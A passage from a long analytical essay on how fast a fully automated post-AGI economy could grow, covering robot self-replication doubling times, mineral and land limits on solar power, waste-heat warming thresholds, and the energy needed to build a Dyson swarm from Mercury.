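Materials also take time to process, plants take time to build, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. These delays bring the doubling time to 16 days. Binder considered four versions of the design, with and without storage and long-distance transmission, and got minimum doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

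Some of the components are unproven. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached an efficiency of 28 percent in the laboratory, but no one makes them at close to the necessary scale. The battery relies on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. The factories are hypothetical, and Binder used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to work out how light they could be. For most steps, he assumed that plants would recover the energy invested in them up to six times faster than the nearest present-day industry does, and for the vehicles that deliver materials, he assumed 19 times faster.

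### Robots that build robots

A year before Binder's series, Davidson and Rose Hadshar got a similar initial rate by cruder methods. Their research note, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phone cameras and giving advice. This might raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and a move from office jobs to manual ones. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology (machines that build things on an atomic scale) replaces ordinary robots.

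One of two estimates of how fast the number of robots could double in the robot stage is based on American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, evidently a mistake). At that rate, capital would take about two years to reproduce itself, and less if the factories ran at night and AI managed them better.

Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But someone also has to build the factories that make the robots, and building them in weeks instead of years would be very expensive. Allowing for that lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, though free AI labour might bring it back to a year or less. The main text gives a figure of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".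 The agreement with Binder isn't independent confirmation, because he was one of the two people who suggested the factory calculation to them.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate from there. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles a certain number of times, and if robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. From data on other industries, they guessed that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, roughly the figure for the whole economy, and the initial doubling time is one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, by which time the number of robots would be infinite, so the pattern must break down before then.

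They took days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. (Davidson later discussed the case for weekly doubling with William MacAskill on Forethought's podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*) Some readers thought this too cautious, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But rats multiply that fast only when they have plenty of food they didn't have to grow, whereas a robot economy also has to reproduce its power supply. Binder's minimum of 9 to 23 days includes the power supply, so it is better evidence for doubling times of weeks than the animal comparison.

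Robot production is at a very early stage. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated output in 2025 and how fast it had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
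| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots are already doubling faster than Binder's central rate, but from a very small base, and buyers mostly want them for research or publicity. Industrial arms, which do useful work in large numbers, take eight years to double. Denain and Rivière also studied sudden jumps in demand. The yearly growth factor of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25 before wartime mobilisation to 2.8 after it. In the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying those multipliers to established types of robot gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months, close to what Binder and Forethought expect.

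The tightest bottleneck in making humanoid robots is currently the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs between 20 and 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest kinds, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if builders can spend as much as they need, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

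The study covers the years before robots do much of the work of building robots, so it can't confirm that yearly doubling could continue for decades. It does make the start of Binder's transition look reasonable, with his model passing 20 million robots in about the fourth year.

### Objections to rapid growth

A common worry is that chip supply will limit growth, because every robot needs computing and chip factories are among the most complex and slowest to build. Binder replied to one reader that chips make up a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that such an economy can make up for long construction times by building more factories at once. The number of AI chips made each year is already doubling roughly annually, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. But Binder's reply is about an economy that already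 has the right mix of capital, and the reader was at least as worried about the first few doublings. Binder also conceded that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed, though he didn't expect the slowdown to last.

The problem extends to other complicated machines. Input-output tables add up dollars, so they treat the products of one industry as interchangeable. A dollar spent on a reducer counts the same as a dollar spent on a pump, so the total for machinery would not show a shortage of reducers. Binder acknowledges that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck in this way. Even tables that distinguish about 400 industries are too coarse to reveal it.

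Another objection is that people might not want so much. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that countries and companies would keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. If two countries of equal size can both grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years.

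A tenfold increase takes only three or four doublings, whereas matching the sunlight that reaches Earth takes thirteen. Ordinary consumer demand could therefore start explosive growth, but the last nine or ten doublings would need another source of demand, such as military competition or a vast expansion of computing. Limited demand is a stronger reason to doubt that growth would reach the physical ceiling than to doubt that explosive growth would occur.

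Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks a complete stop very unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. This is a good reason to think an industrial explosion would start somewhere, but a weaker reason to think it would cover the planet, since a permissive country can't put solar panels on its neighbours' land without their consent or a war. His range of 1 to 2 per year also assumes that AGI eliminates the time spent waiting for permits.

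The broadest criticism is that none of this shows what will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Growth speeds up much more slowly in a model that the economists Jones and Tonetti fitted to the history of automation. In that model, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and only 19 percent higher in 2060, because the tasks people still do hold back everything else.

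Binder answers that workers can move to the tasks that machines can't yet do. If machines take over 19 tasks out of 20, everyone can work on the twentieth, and output can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. He expects someone to have automated the last task by then. The two models differ mainly in how quickly automation becomes complete. Jones and Tonetti assume it spreads gradually, as in the past, while Binder starts from the point when it is complete. His rates are best read as estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Estimating the probability that such an economy will ever exist requires other evidence.

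### Years to Earth's ceiling

In an economy at its Von Neumann growth rate, every industry grows at the same rate, so energy use grows as fast as output. As long as production methods stay the same, the rates can therefore go into the saturation formula, T = ln(C/E)/r, without correcting for rising output per joule. For the sunlight that reaches Earth, ln(C/E) is 9.12.

| Economy | Growth rate per year | Years until energy use equals the sunlight reaching Earth |
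|---|---|---|
| Growing 30 percent a year | 0.262 | 35 |
| Binder's estimate after costlier extraction, delays and consumption | 0.32 | 29 |
| Running on present-day solar power, with everything reinvested | 0.48 | 19 |
| Binder's central rate | 0.788 | 12 |
| Top of his range for older and cheaper methods | 2 | 5 |

Changing from today's proportions would add roughly two years to the faster cases. Limits on land, minerals and waste heat would probably slow growth before the economy used this much energy.

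The 19-year middle case is easier to defend than the 12-year one. The 12-year case uses the central rate of 0.788, which assumes today's fuels, but an economy can't grow 9,200-fold on fossil fuels when a fourfold expansion would nearly exhaust the oil. Keeping up that pace for 12 years would require solar panels or reactors that take much less energy and equipment to build than present ones. The 19-year case needs no better technology, apart from the AI and robots and enough storage to get through the night, but it assumes that people consume only the minimum needed for production. If the solar economy reinvested only half its output, the same growth would take 38 years.

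A doubling time of 16 days would bring energy use to the same ceiling in seven months. The 16-day figure is an upper bound on speed because it is based only on the energy supply. Every other industry would also have to double in 16 days, and most are far slower. Binder calculated that if energy were free, an economy using present methods would grow at 1.5 per year instead of 1.15 and would still take more than five months to double, because steel and machine tools would limit growth. Chips, vehicles and robots have longer supply chains than solar film, and he thinks they might well be the tighter constraint. No one has yet estimated how quickly those industries could reproduce themselves if engineers redesigned them for speed.

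## Earth's ceiling: sunlight, land, minerals and waste heat

If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would match the sunlight that reaches Earth after 35 years, but growth would hit other limits well before then. Solar panels can't collect most of that sunlight, and they take up land and metal. Energy from other sources heats the planet. Which limit growth would reach first depends mainly on where the energy comes from.

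### From sunlight to electricity

Earth intercepts 174 PW of sunlight, reflects about 30 percent of it and absorbs the other 122 PW. Solar panels on the ground can catch only what gets through the atmosphere, and they turn only part of that into electricity.

Binder's plastic-film panels, spread over all of Earth's land, would deliver 6 PW, some 320 times present energy use. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels with an efficiency of 25 percent would turn that into 50 watts, and losses to dust, heat and wiring would leave 40, which is then multiplied by a land area of about 150 million square kilometres. Energy use growing 30 percent a year would reach 6 PW in 22 years. At the growth rate of 0.48 per year that Binder calculated for an economy running on today's solar panels, it would take 12.

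Even 6 PW is a high estimate, because it counts Antarctica as a sunny site and leaves no land for anything else. The first three rows of the table all use Binder's 40 watts per square metre.

| Ceiling | Power | Multiple of present use | Years at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 0.6 PW | 32 | 13 |
| Panels on all land | 6 PW | 320 | 22 |
| Panels on all land and ocean | 20 PW | 1,100 | 27 |
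| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 122 PW | 6,400 | 33 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 174 PW | 9,200 | 35 |

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave a higher estimate in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He supposed that an economy could harvest 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which he rounded to a million watts per person, more than 400 times current use. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, that power could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. It could instead run 10,000 robots per person, each using 100 watts, as a human body does. Hiring 50,000 skilled people around the clock at $100 an hour would cost about $44 billion a year, which Shulman rounded up to more than $50 billion.

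Five to 10 percent of the sunlight is 9 to 17 PW, more than Binder's panels could deliver from all the land on Earth. Getting that much would take floating panels on the oceans or much better panels on land. Shulman thinks cells with several light-absorbing layers could reach 40 or 50 percent efficiency, and he puts the theoretical limit at around 77 percent.

Plants and algae use very little of Earth's sunlight. Shulman put the amount they capture at around 10^14 watts, about five times what people use. Human energy use growing 30 percent a year would pass that in a little over six years. One reason they capture so little is that nutrients sink, leaving too few in the sunlit surface water of most of the ocean to support much life. A lack of nutrients wouldn't limit solar panels, but they do need metals.

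### Metals for the panels

Binder added up the materials his solar power system would need, including those for batteries and 1,000 km of transmission lines. The table compares his totals with reserves and resources, which he took mostly from the US Geological Survey. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and resources also include poorer or less certain deposits. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

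| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
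| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first. Demand for them would exceed reserves at 60 to 70 TW, which an economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach within five years. Neither shortage looks serious. Seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine, though extracting it costs more than mining. Caesium is harder to obtain, but the design uses it only in the light-absorbing layer, and Binder thinks engineers could do without it. Demand for tin would exceed reserves at around 500 TW.

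Copper and nickel are more of a problem, because the cables, converters and batteries contain so much of them. By the figures in Binder's table, a 1 PW system would need nine tenths of the world's copper reserves. Known copper resources would run out at 1.7 PW, when panels covered less than a third of the land, and the nickel in the table would run out sooner, at about 1.4 PW. Binder says that copper would start to limit construction only once panels covered most of the land, but for it to last that long, miners would have to find over three times as much as the table lists.

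If nothing could replace copper, solar power would stop growing after 17 years instead of 22. But aluminium also conducts electricity well, and Binder already assumes it is used for long-distance lines. Aluminium cables have to be thicker, so the panels would take more energy to build and the economy would grow more slowly. Most of the nickel is in the batteries, and an economy could save some of it by running more factories only in daylight.

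These totals are for the material in use at any one time, and Binder's panels last only a year. If robots recycled every worn-out panel, the totals would be enough. Without recycling, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to mine more than four times as much. The table also leaves out the factories, robots and computers that would use the power.

### How much heat the planet can shed

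Nuclear fusion needs little land and its fuel is plentiful, but its waste heat would still limit growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimated that seawater's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could yield 1.6×10^31 joules. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, that supply would last 86 years, but the planet would be far too hot to live on long before it ran out.

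A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it takes in. Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometres, so the 122 PW of sunlight it absorbs is an average of 239 watts per square metre. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature T, measured from absolute zero in kelvins (K):

σT⁴ = 239 W/m²

With σ = 5.67×10^−8, T is 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature Earth appears to have from space. The surface is warmer, averaging 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases trap some of the outgoing heat.

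Suppose that people release extra heat Q per square metre. The planet then warms by ΔT, until it radiates the extra heat as well:

σ(T + ΔT)⁴ = 239 + Q

Because of the fourth power, a small rise in temperature goes a long way. To radiate 1 percent more heat, the planet has to become only about a quarter of a percent warmer. For small amounts of heat

ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × (Q / 239)

Waste heat equal to one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would be 1.2 PW, or 2.4 watts per square metre. It would warm the planet by about 0.6 K, or 0.7 K if the temperature of the warmer surface rises by the same percentage. 1.2 PW is about 64 times present energy use. Energy use growing 30 percent a year would reach that level in 16 years.

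Feedbacks would then amplify the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground. By standard estimates, these effects would roughly triple the direct warming, to about 2 K. For comparison, Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives 2.7 watts per square metre as the heating from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. So after 16 years of explosive growth on fusion power, waste heat would be warming Earth almost as strongly as those gases do now.

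The 1.2 PW figure is a convenient round number for the point where waste heat becomes as large a climate problem as the present one, not a threshold at which the planet would suddenly fail.

The simple formula agrees fairly well with detailed models. Balbi and Lingam used it to estimate the warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, a level that an earlier study had projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100. They got 0.36 K, while the climate simulations in that study gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

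More efficient machines would not remove the limit. A motor turns most of its electricity into motion, but friction soon turns the motion into heat. Even if some technology cut waste heat to a tenth of the energy used, the economy would reach the same limit 8.8 years later.

### Why solar power heats the planet less

The heat limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the surface. This includes energy from coal, which would have stayed underground, and from uranium, which would have decayed very slowly. It also includes power beamed down from satellites, because most of that sunlight would have missed Earth.

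Solar panels on the ground don't add to the total heat released. Sunlight that falls on bare earth turns to heat on the spot. If a panel catches it first, the same energy turns to heat a little later, in a factory or a computer. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, described computing on solar or wind power as thermodynamically safe.

It is safe only if the panels are no darker than whatever they cover. A panel that replaces bright ground absorbs light that would have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam give a formula for the extra heat:

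extra heat = P × (A − A_p) / (1 − A_p)

P is the power the panels capture, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflected without them, and A_p is the share the panels reflect. On a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight, perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt captured, while fusion would add a full watt for every watt produced.

But the formula counts all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, so real panels add more heat per unit of useful power than it implies. Binder's panels convert only a fifth of the sunlight to electricity. If they reflected 10 percent of the light and the desert sand beneath them had reflected 30 percent, they would add heat equal to a fifth of the sunlight, the same amount as the electricity they produce. Solar power would then warm the planet as much as fusion. Over dark forest or open water, the same panels might add no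 heat.

Suppose panels made the land they covered 10 percentage points less reflective on average. Covering all land would then add about 3 PW of heat, half as much as getting 6 PW from fusion. The extra heat would pass 1.2 PW after 18 years of 30 percent growth, when panels covered two fifths of the land. Switching from fusion to solar would therefore delay the same warming by only about two and a half years, unless people put bright surfaces elsewhere to reflect more light.

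Heat also builds up where people use energy, whatever the energy source. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of how human-made heat warms cities, gives one estimate that this heat would raise the air temperature by 1.4 K every hour if nothing carried it away. Wind and rising air remove much of it. An economy 64 times larger would release far more heat in its industrial districts, which could become unbearable well before the planet as a whole did.

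### From uncomfortable to uninhabitable

Balbi and Lingam asked how long any technological species could keep growing before it ruined its planet. They used two warming thresholds. The first is a rapid warming of about 6 K, which could make biodiversity collapse worldwide, according to some ecological models. The second is 42 K, which would bring the surface to about 330 K. At that temperature so much water vapour rises high into the atmosphere that the planet gradually loses its oceans to space. They also mention an earlier estimate that 12 K of warming would make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals.

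They assumed that energy use grew by 1, 2 or 3 percent a year, starting from about 0.7 TW in 1800. At 1 percent, the planet would cross dangerous thresholds within roughly 1,000 years. The table applies their temperature formula to growth from today's 19 TW, assuming all the energy comes from sources that add heat. It shows how many years it would take for energy use to be high enough to eventually cause each amount of warming, not counting feedbacks.

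| Surface warming | Heat released | 1 percent | 3 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1.2 PW | 418 | 141 | 16 |
| 6 K (biodiversity may collapse) | 10 PW | 635 | 214 | 24 |
| 12 K (large areas too hot for people) | 22 PW | 707 | 238 | 27 |
| 42 K (oceans begin to disappear) | 88 PW | 849 | 286 | 32 |
| 85 K (surface at boiling point) | 220 PW | 941 | 317 | 36 |

At 1 percent growth, biodiversity would collapse about two centuries before the oceans were lost, but at 30 percent the gap would be eight years. The later rows probably overestimate the time available, because feedbacks would make Earth reach each temperature sooner.

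Balbi and Lingam also calculated the most power a species could use before its planet lost its water, even if the planet started at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone. They got 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, or 0.3 to 1 PW. This can't be right, because by their own formula 1 PW would warm Earth by only about 0.6 K. They seem to have expressed sunlight as a multiple of what Earth receives and then forgotten to convert it to watts. Converting it raises the limit to about 1.2 on the scale, and the longest a species could grow at 1 percent a year from under 1,000 years to about 1,400. The thresholds in the table don't depend on this calculation.

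The last row corresponds to what Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin Limit, the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They calculate that this would take 67 years if energy use grows by 15 percent a year. They started from 255 K, Earth's temperature as seen from space. Starting from the actual surface temperature would shorten the time to 62 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people could not survive anywhere near that long in either case.

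The 15 percent is also easy to misread. It is the recent growth rate of data centres' power demand, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses. If data centres alone kept growing at that rate, they would take about a century to produce as much heat. Nor is all of that demand AI. They say that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, whereas the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives that share for data centres of every kind. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.)

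### The 6.5-year countdown

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) projects that heat from human activity will push Earth past a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that AI could shorten this to four or five. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the 6.5-year figure.

Zhu and Zhu assume that warming the planet by 1 °C requires 4.76×10^23 joules, most of which goes into the upper ocean. They put the world 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as a tipping point, and this leaves a budget of 1.42×10^23 joules. Earth currently takes in 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19×10^22 joules a year. At that rate, it would use up the budget in 6.5 years.

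But almost none of the 2.19×10^22 joules is waste heat. Most of it is energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases kept from escaping to space. People use 6×10^20 joules of energy a year, about 3% of the total, and AI's share is much smaller. Zhu and Zhu call AI's share a minor factor at present and leave it out of the calculation that gives 6.5 years.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 GW, or about 0.0001 watts per square metre when spread over the globe. If every data centre shut down tomorrow and took its waste heat with it, the countdown would lengthen by about four and a half hours. (The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them matters more, but that is the ordinary greenhouse effect.)

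To bring the date forward to five years, AI would have to add an average of about 200 TW of heat over that time. This is more than ten times the world's energy use and nearly 4,000 times what data centres used in 2025. Bringing it forward to four years would take about 430 TW. Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and at that pace would take more than 60 years to reach even 1.2 PW.

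Under the same budget, if all energy use grew explosively, by 30 percent a year from today's level, the heat people released would total 1.42×10^23 joules after about 16 years, when energy use would be 1.2 PW. Even if Earth radiated none of it away, the planet would have warmed by only 0.3 °C. The oceans take decades to warm up, so temperatures would lag well behind an economy that grew tenfold every nine years, and people would build enough power stations to cause much more warming while the temperature had risen only modestly.

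### Leaving, shading or stopping early

One way around the heat limit is to move industry off the planet. Shulman points out that computing and other industries that produce information don't have to be near their customers. A drug design made in orbit can be sent to Earth by radio, which adds almost no heat. Orbital data centres are an early version of this. Moving production into space works less well for steel, and not at all for energy that people want to use at home. Balbi and Lingam see expansion into space as the main way for a species to keep growing without overheating its planet, though they doubt that even this could continue indefinitely.

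Another possibility is to let in less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam list several methods, including spraying reflective particles into the air, putting sunshades in space and moving Earth to a wider orbit. Blocking 1 percent of sunlight would cancel the heat from 1.2 PW of fusion power. Cancelling 10 PW would mean blocking about 8.5 percent, which would also leave less light for crops and solar panels. If a sunshade blocked all sunlight, Earth could radiate 122 PW of human-made heat at its present temperature, which would allow about 17 and a half more years of growth.

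Removing greenhouse gases would also help by letting more heat escape. Removing all that people have added would offset about 1.4 PW of waste heat and postpone the same amount of warming by about three years.

People could also decide to stop earlier. Shulman expects that a very rich society could keep its oceans free of floating platforms if it wanted to, and move energy-intensive industries to space to protect nature. Setting aside nine tenths of the land would end solar growth only 8.8 years sooner, in year 13 instead of year 22, but it would leave the economy on Earth with a tenth of the energy it would otherwise have for as long as the rule lasted.

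Researchers who search for alien technology have begun to take such restraint seriously. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) uses the term "luminosity limit" for the point at which a civilisation consumes all the starlight available in the region it occupies. All ten of its scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now stay below that limit, and Balbi and Lingam note that energy use has stopped growing in half of them. A later paper in the series, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), adds that thermodynamics may put the limit out of reach anyway. The scenarios are stories that researchers built to be consistent, so they show that a civilisation could stop growing before it reaches the limit, but not that it would.

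Competition between countries would make stopping harder. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface falls on the oceans and Antarctica, largely outside any state's territory. Shulman thinks a country with a head start in robotics could gain a lasting advantage by claiming unused resources. Waste heat is even harder to control, because a country can warm its neighbours' climate with fusion plants inside its own borders. Preventing that would take an international agreement, and if the talks lasted five years, energy use growing by 30 percent a year would nearly quadruple in that time.

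## The solar system's ceiling: capturing the Sun's output

The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth intercepts. Collecting all of it would allow another 31 doublings of energy use, or 82 more years of growth at 30 percent a year. The same growth would take 45 years at 0.48 per year, the rate Binder calculated for an economy running on today's solar panels.

Nachtrieb and Smith call the Sun's total output the Dyson Limit. At their assumed growth rate of 0.15 per year, energy use would rise from today's level to that limit in about 204 years.

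Most of the new energy would have to be used in space, by factories and computers located there, because using it on Earth would overheat the planet.

### Separate collectors instead of a shell

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) traces the idea of surrounding a star to collect its light, as a Dyson swarm would, to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. In his 1960 paper, Dyson imagined taking Jupiter apart and spreading its material around the Sun in a layer two to three metres thick. Many readers pictured a solid shell, and Dyson soon explained that such a shell is mechanically impossible. The Sun's gravity would not hold it in place, so a small push could set it drifting until it hit the Sun, and a comet could break the shell.

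In a swarm, each collector orbits the Sun independently. It is under little stress, so a thin sheet of ordinary material is enough. Builders can also add collectors one at a time. The first starts producing power as soon as it reaches its orbit, and that power can help make the next.

A swarm would need traffic control, and its collectors would sometimes shade one another, but neither problem changes the timescale much. If the swarm missed a tenth of the Sun's light, growth of 30 percent a year would reach the ceiling about five months sooner.

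### One percent of Mercury

The material needed depends on the collectors' distance from the Sun. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2×10^22 square metres, about 80 million times the surface of Earth. The table shows what it would take to cover such a sphere with film weighing 100 grams per square metre, as Binder's plastic solar panels do.

| Distance from the Sun | Sunlight per square metre | Mass of film | Share of Mercury's mass |
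|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's | 9,000 W | 4.2×10^21 kg | 1.3 percent |
| Earth's | 1,350 W | 2.8×10^22 kg | 9 percent |
| Mars's | 580 W | 6.5×10^22 kg | 20 percent |

The film could not be plastic at Mercury's distance, because the outside of a complete swarm there would be about 360 °C. Smith gives the composition of Mercury's crust by weight as 41 percent oxygen, 29 percent silicon, 10 percent magnesium and 7 percent aluminium, but only 1 percent iron, since most of the planet's iron is in its core. The crust is about 35 km thick and weighs nearly twice as much as the film, so builders would not have to dig down to the core, though they would probably have to make part of the film from glass or other oxides.

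Besides film to catch light, a working economy would need supports, cables, computers, factories and radiators, and the radiators might weigh far more than the film. Lightweight radiators at about 40 °C could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* Those on the International Space Station shed 13 watts per kilogram. If a swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into electricity and used it all in machines kept at 40 °C, the cooling system would weigh between one and just over two times as much as Mercury, even with the lightweight radiators.

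Hotter machines would need much less material, because a radiator of the same size sheds about 16 times as much heat at 360 °C. A full swarm could therefore require anywhere from 1 percent of a small planet's material to more than all of it, depending mostly on how hot the machinery can run. But at a growth rate of 30 percent a year, a tenfold shortage of material would end growth only 8.8 years earlier.

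### Eighty minutes of the Sun's output

Gravity holds a planet together, and taking it apart means lifting every piece away from the rest. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, the energy required is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For Mercury this comes to 1.8×10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the sunlight reaching Earth would take over 300,000 years to supply it.

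Using only part of the planet takes much less energy. The blogger thequantummilkman noted in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that removing a small fraction α of a planet's mass takes about 5α/3 of the energy needed to take apart the whole planet. The energy per kilogram is higher than average because the outer layers have to escape the gravity of nearly the whole planet, while the last rocks have almost no gravity to escape. Material for the 100-gram film would take 3.8×10^28 joules, equal to 100 seconds of the Sun's output or 6,900 years of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

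No economy on Earth could store that much energy in advance, so early collectors would have to power the launch of later ones. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so a square metre of film weighing 100 grams takes 0.9 megajoules. In orbit it receives 9,000 watts. Even if only a thirtieth of that energy went into lifting rock, the film would take only 50 minutes to supply as much energy as its own launch used.

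### Dismantling a planet in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, modelled this feedback. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and wanted to know whether a civilisation could power the launch of probes to other galaxies. They allowed themselves any technology that known physics permits and that people might plausibly build, including fully automated factories. Their model rests on these assumptions:

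- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that collectors catch becomes useful power on the planet.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, using electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. Spread around the Sun, it comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.
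- Turning the material into collectors and moving them to their orbits takes five years.

For the first five years, the project has only its original panels, which supply about 3 GW. Then the first collectors start work and the available power jumps. Each five-year wave of new collectors is far larger than the one before, and the waves gradually merge into smooth exponential growth. The last of Mercury's material leaves after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the final four years. The last collectors would start work five years later.

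Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, so the swarm doubles about every eight months. At 30 percent growth a year, the same expansion would take 146 years.

The delay formula from Binder's work, r = k × e^(−rτ), shows which assumptions matter most. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a collector supplies enough energy to launch its own mass in about a day and a half, so k is about 270 per year. With their five-year delay τ, the growth rate r is 1.1 per year, and the calculation gives 31.5 years, close to the published result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

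| Change | Years until the last material leaves Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Ten times as many panels at the start | 29 |
| The unusable half of the rock has to go into space too | 36 |
| Ten times as much energy per kilogram | 50 |
| Film of 100 grams per square metre | 18 |
| Ten years from launch to working collector | 56 |
| One year from launch to working collector | 9 |

Collectors repay the energy used to build them in days, but the next ones take years to come into use, so speed depends mainly on how quickly factories can turn rock into collectors. Doubling this delay adds more time than making every launch ten times as expensive.

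Those factories are also the least detailed part of the model. Launchers, refineries and robots would have to multiply about as fast as the collectors, but Armstrong and Sandberg calculated only the energy needed to launch and process the material. They argued that machines will eventually do anything people can do, and cited a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory. But when Binder added factories to his calculation for solar film on Earth, the growth rate fell by almost half, and the effect could be larger on Mercury.

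The 31-year figure is therefore optimistic. Growth of 30 percent a year is much easier to achieve, because with a five-year delay it requires k to be only about 1 per year. Each collector and the machinery behind it could then take about 280 times as much energy as Armstrong and Sandberg allowed.

### A planet too hot to work on

Their model also sends much of the Sun's output to Mercury, and thequantummilkman asked where the heat would go. If all of the Sun's power turned to heat there, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. No machine could stay solid at that temperature; the most heat-resistant solid thequantummilkman could find melts at around 4,000 K.

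The table gives the shortest time in which launchers could remove the material without heating the surface above a chosen limit. This generously assumes that the launchers release only one joule of heat on the ground for each joule spent lifting rock.

| Hottest surface allowed | Whole planet | Enough for 100-gram film |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K (the toughest materials melt) | 52 years | 1 year |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 170 years | 3.5 years |
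| 2,000 K (iron and rock melt) | 840 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 280 years |

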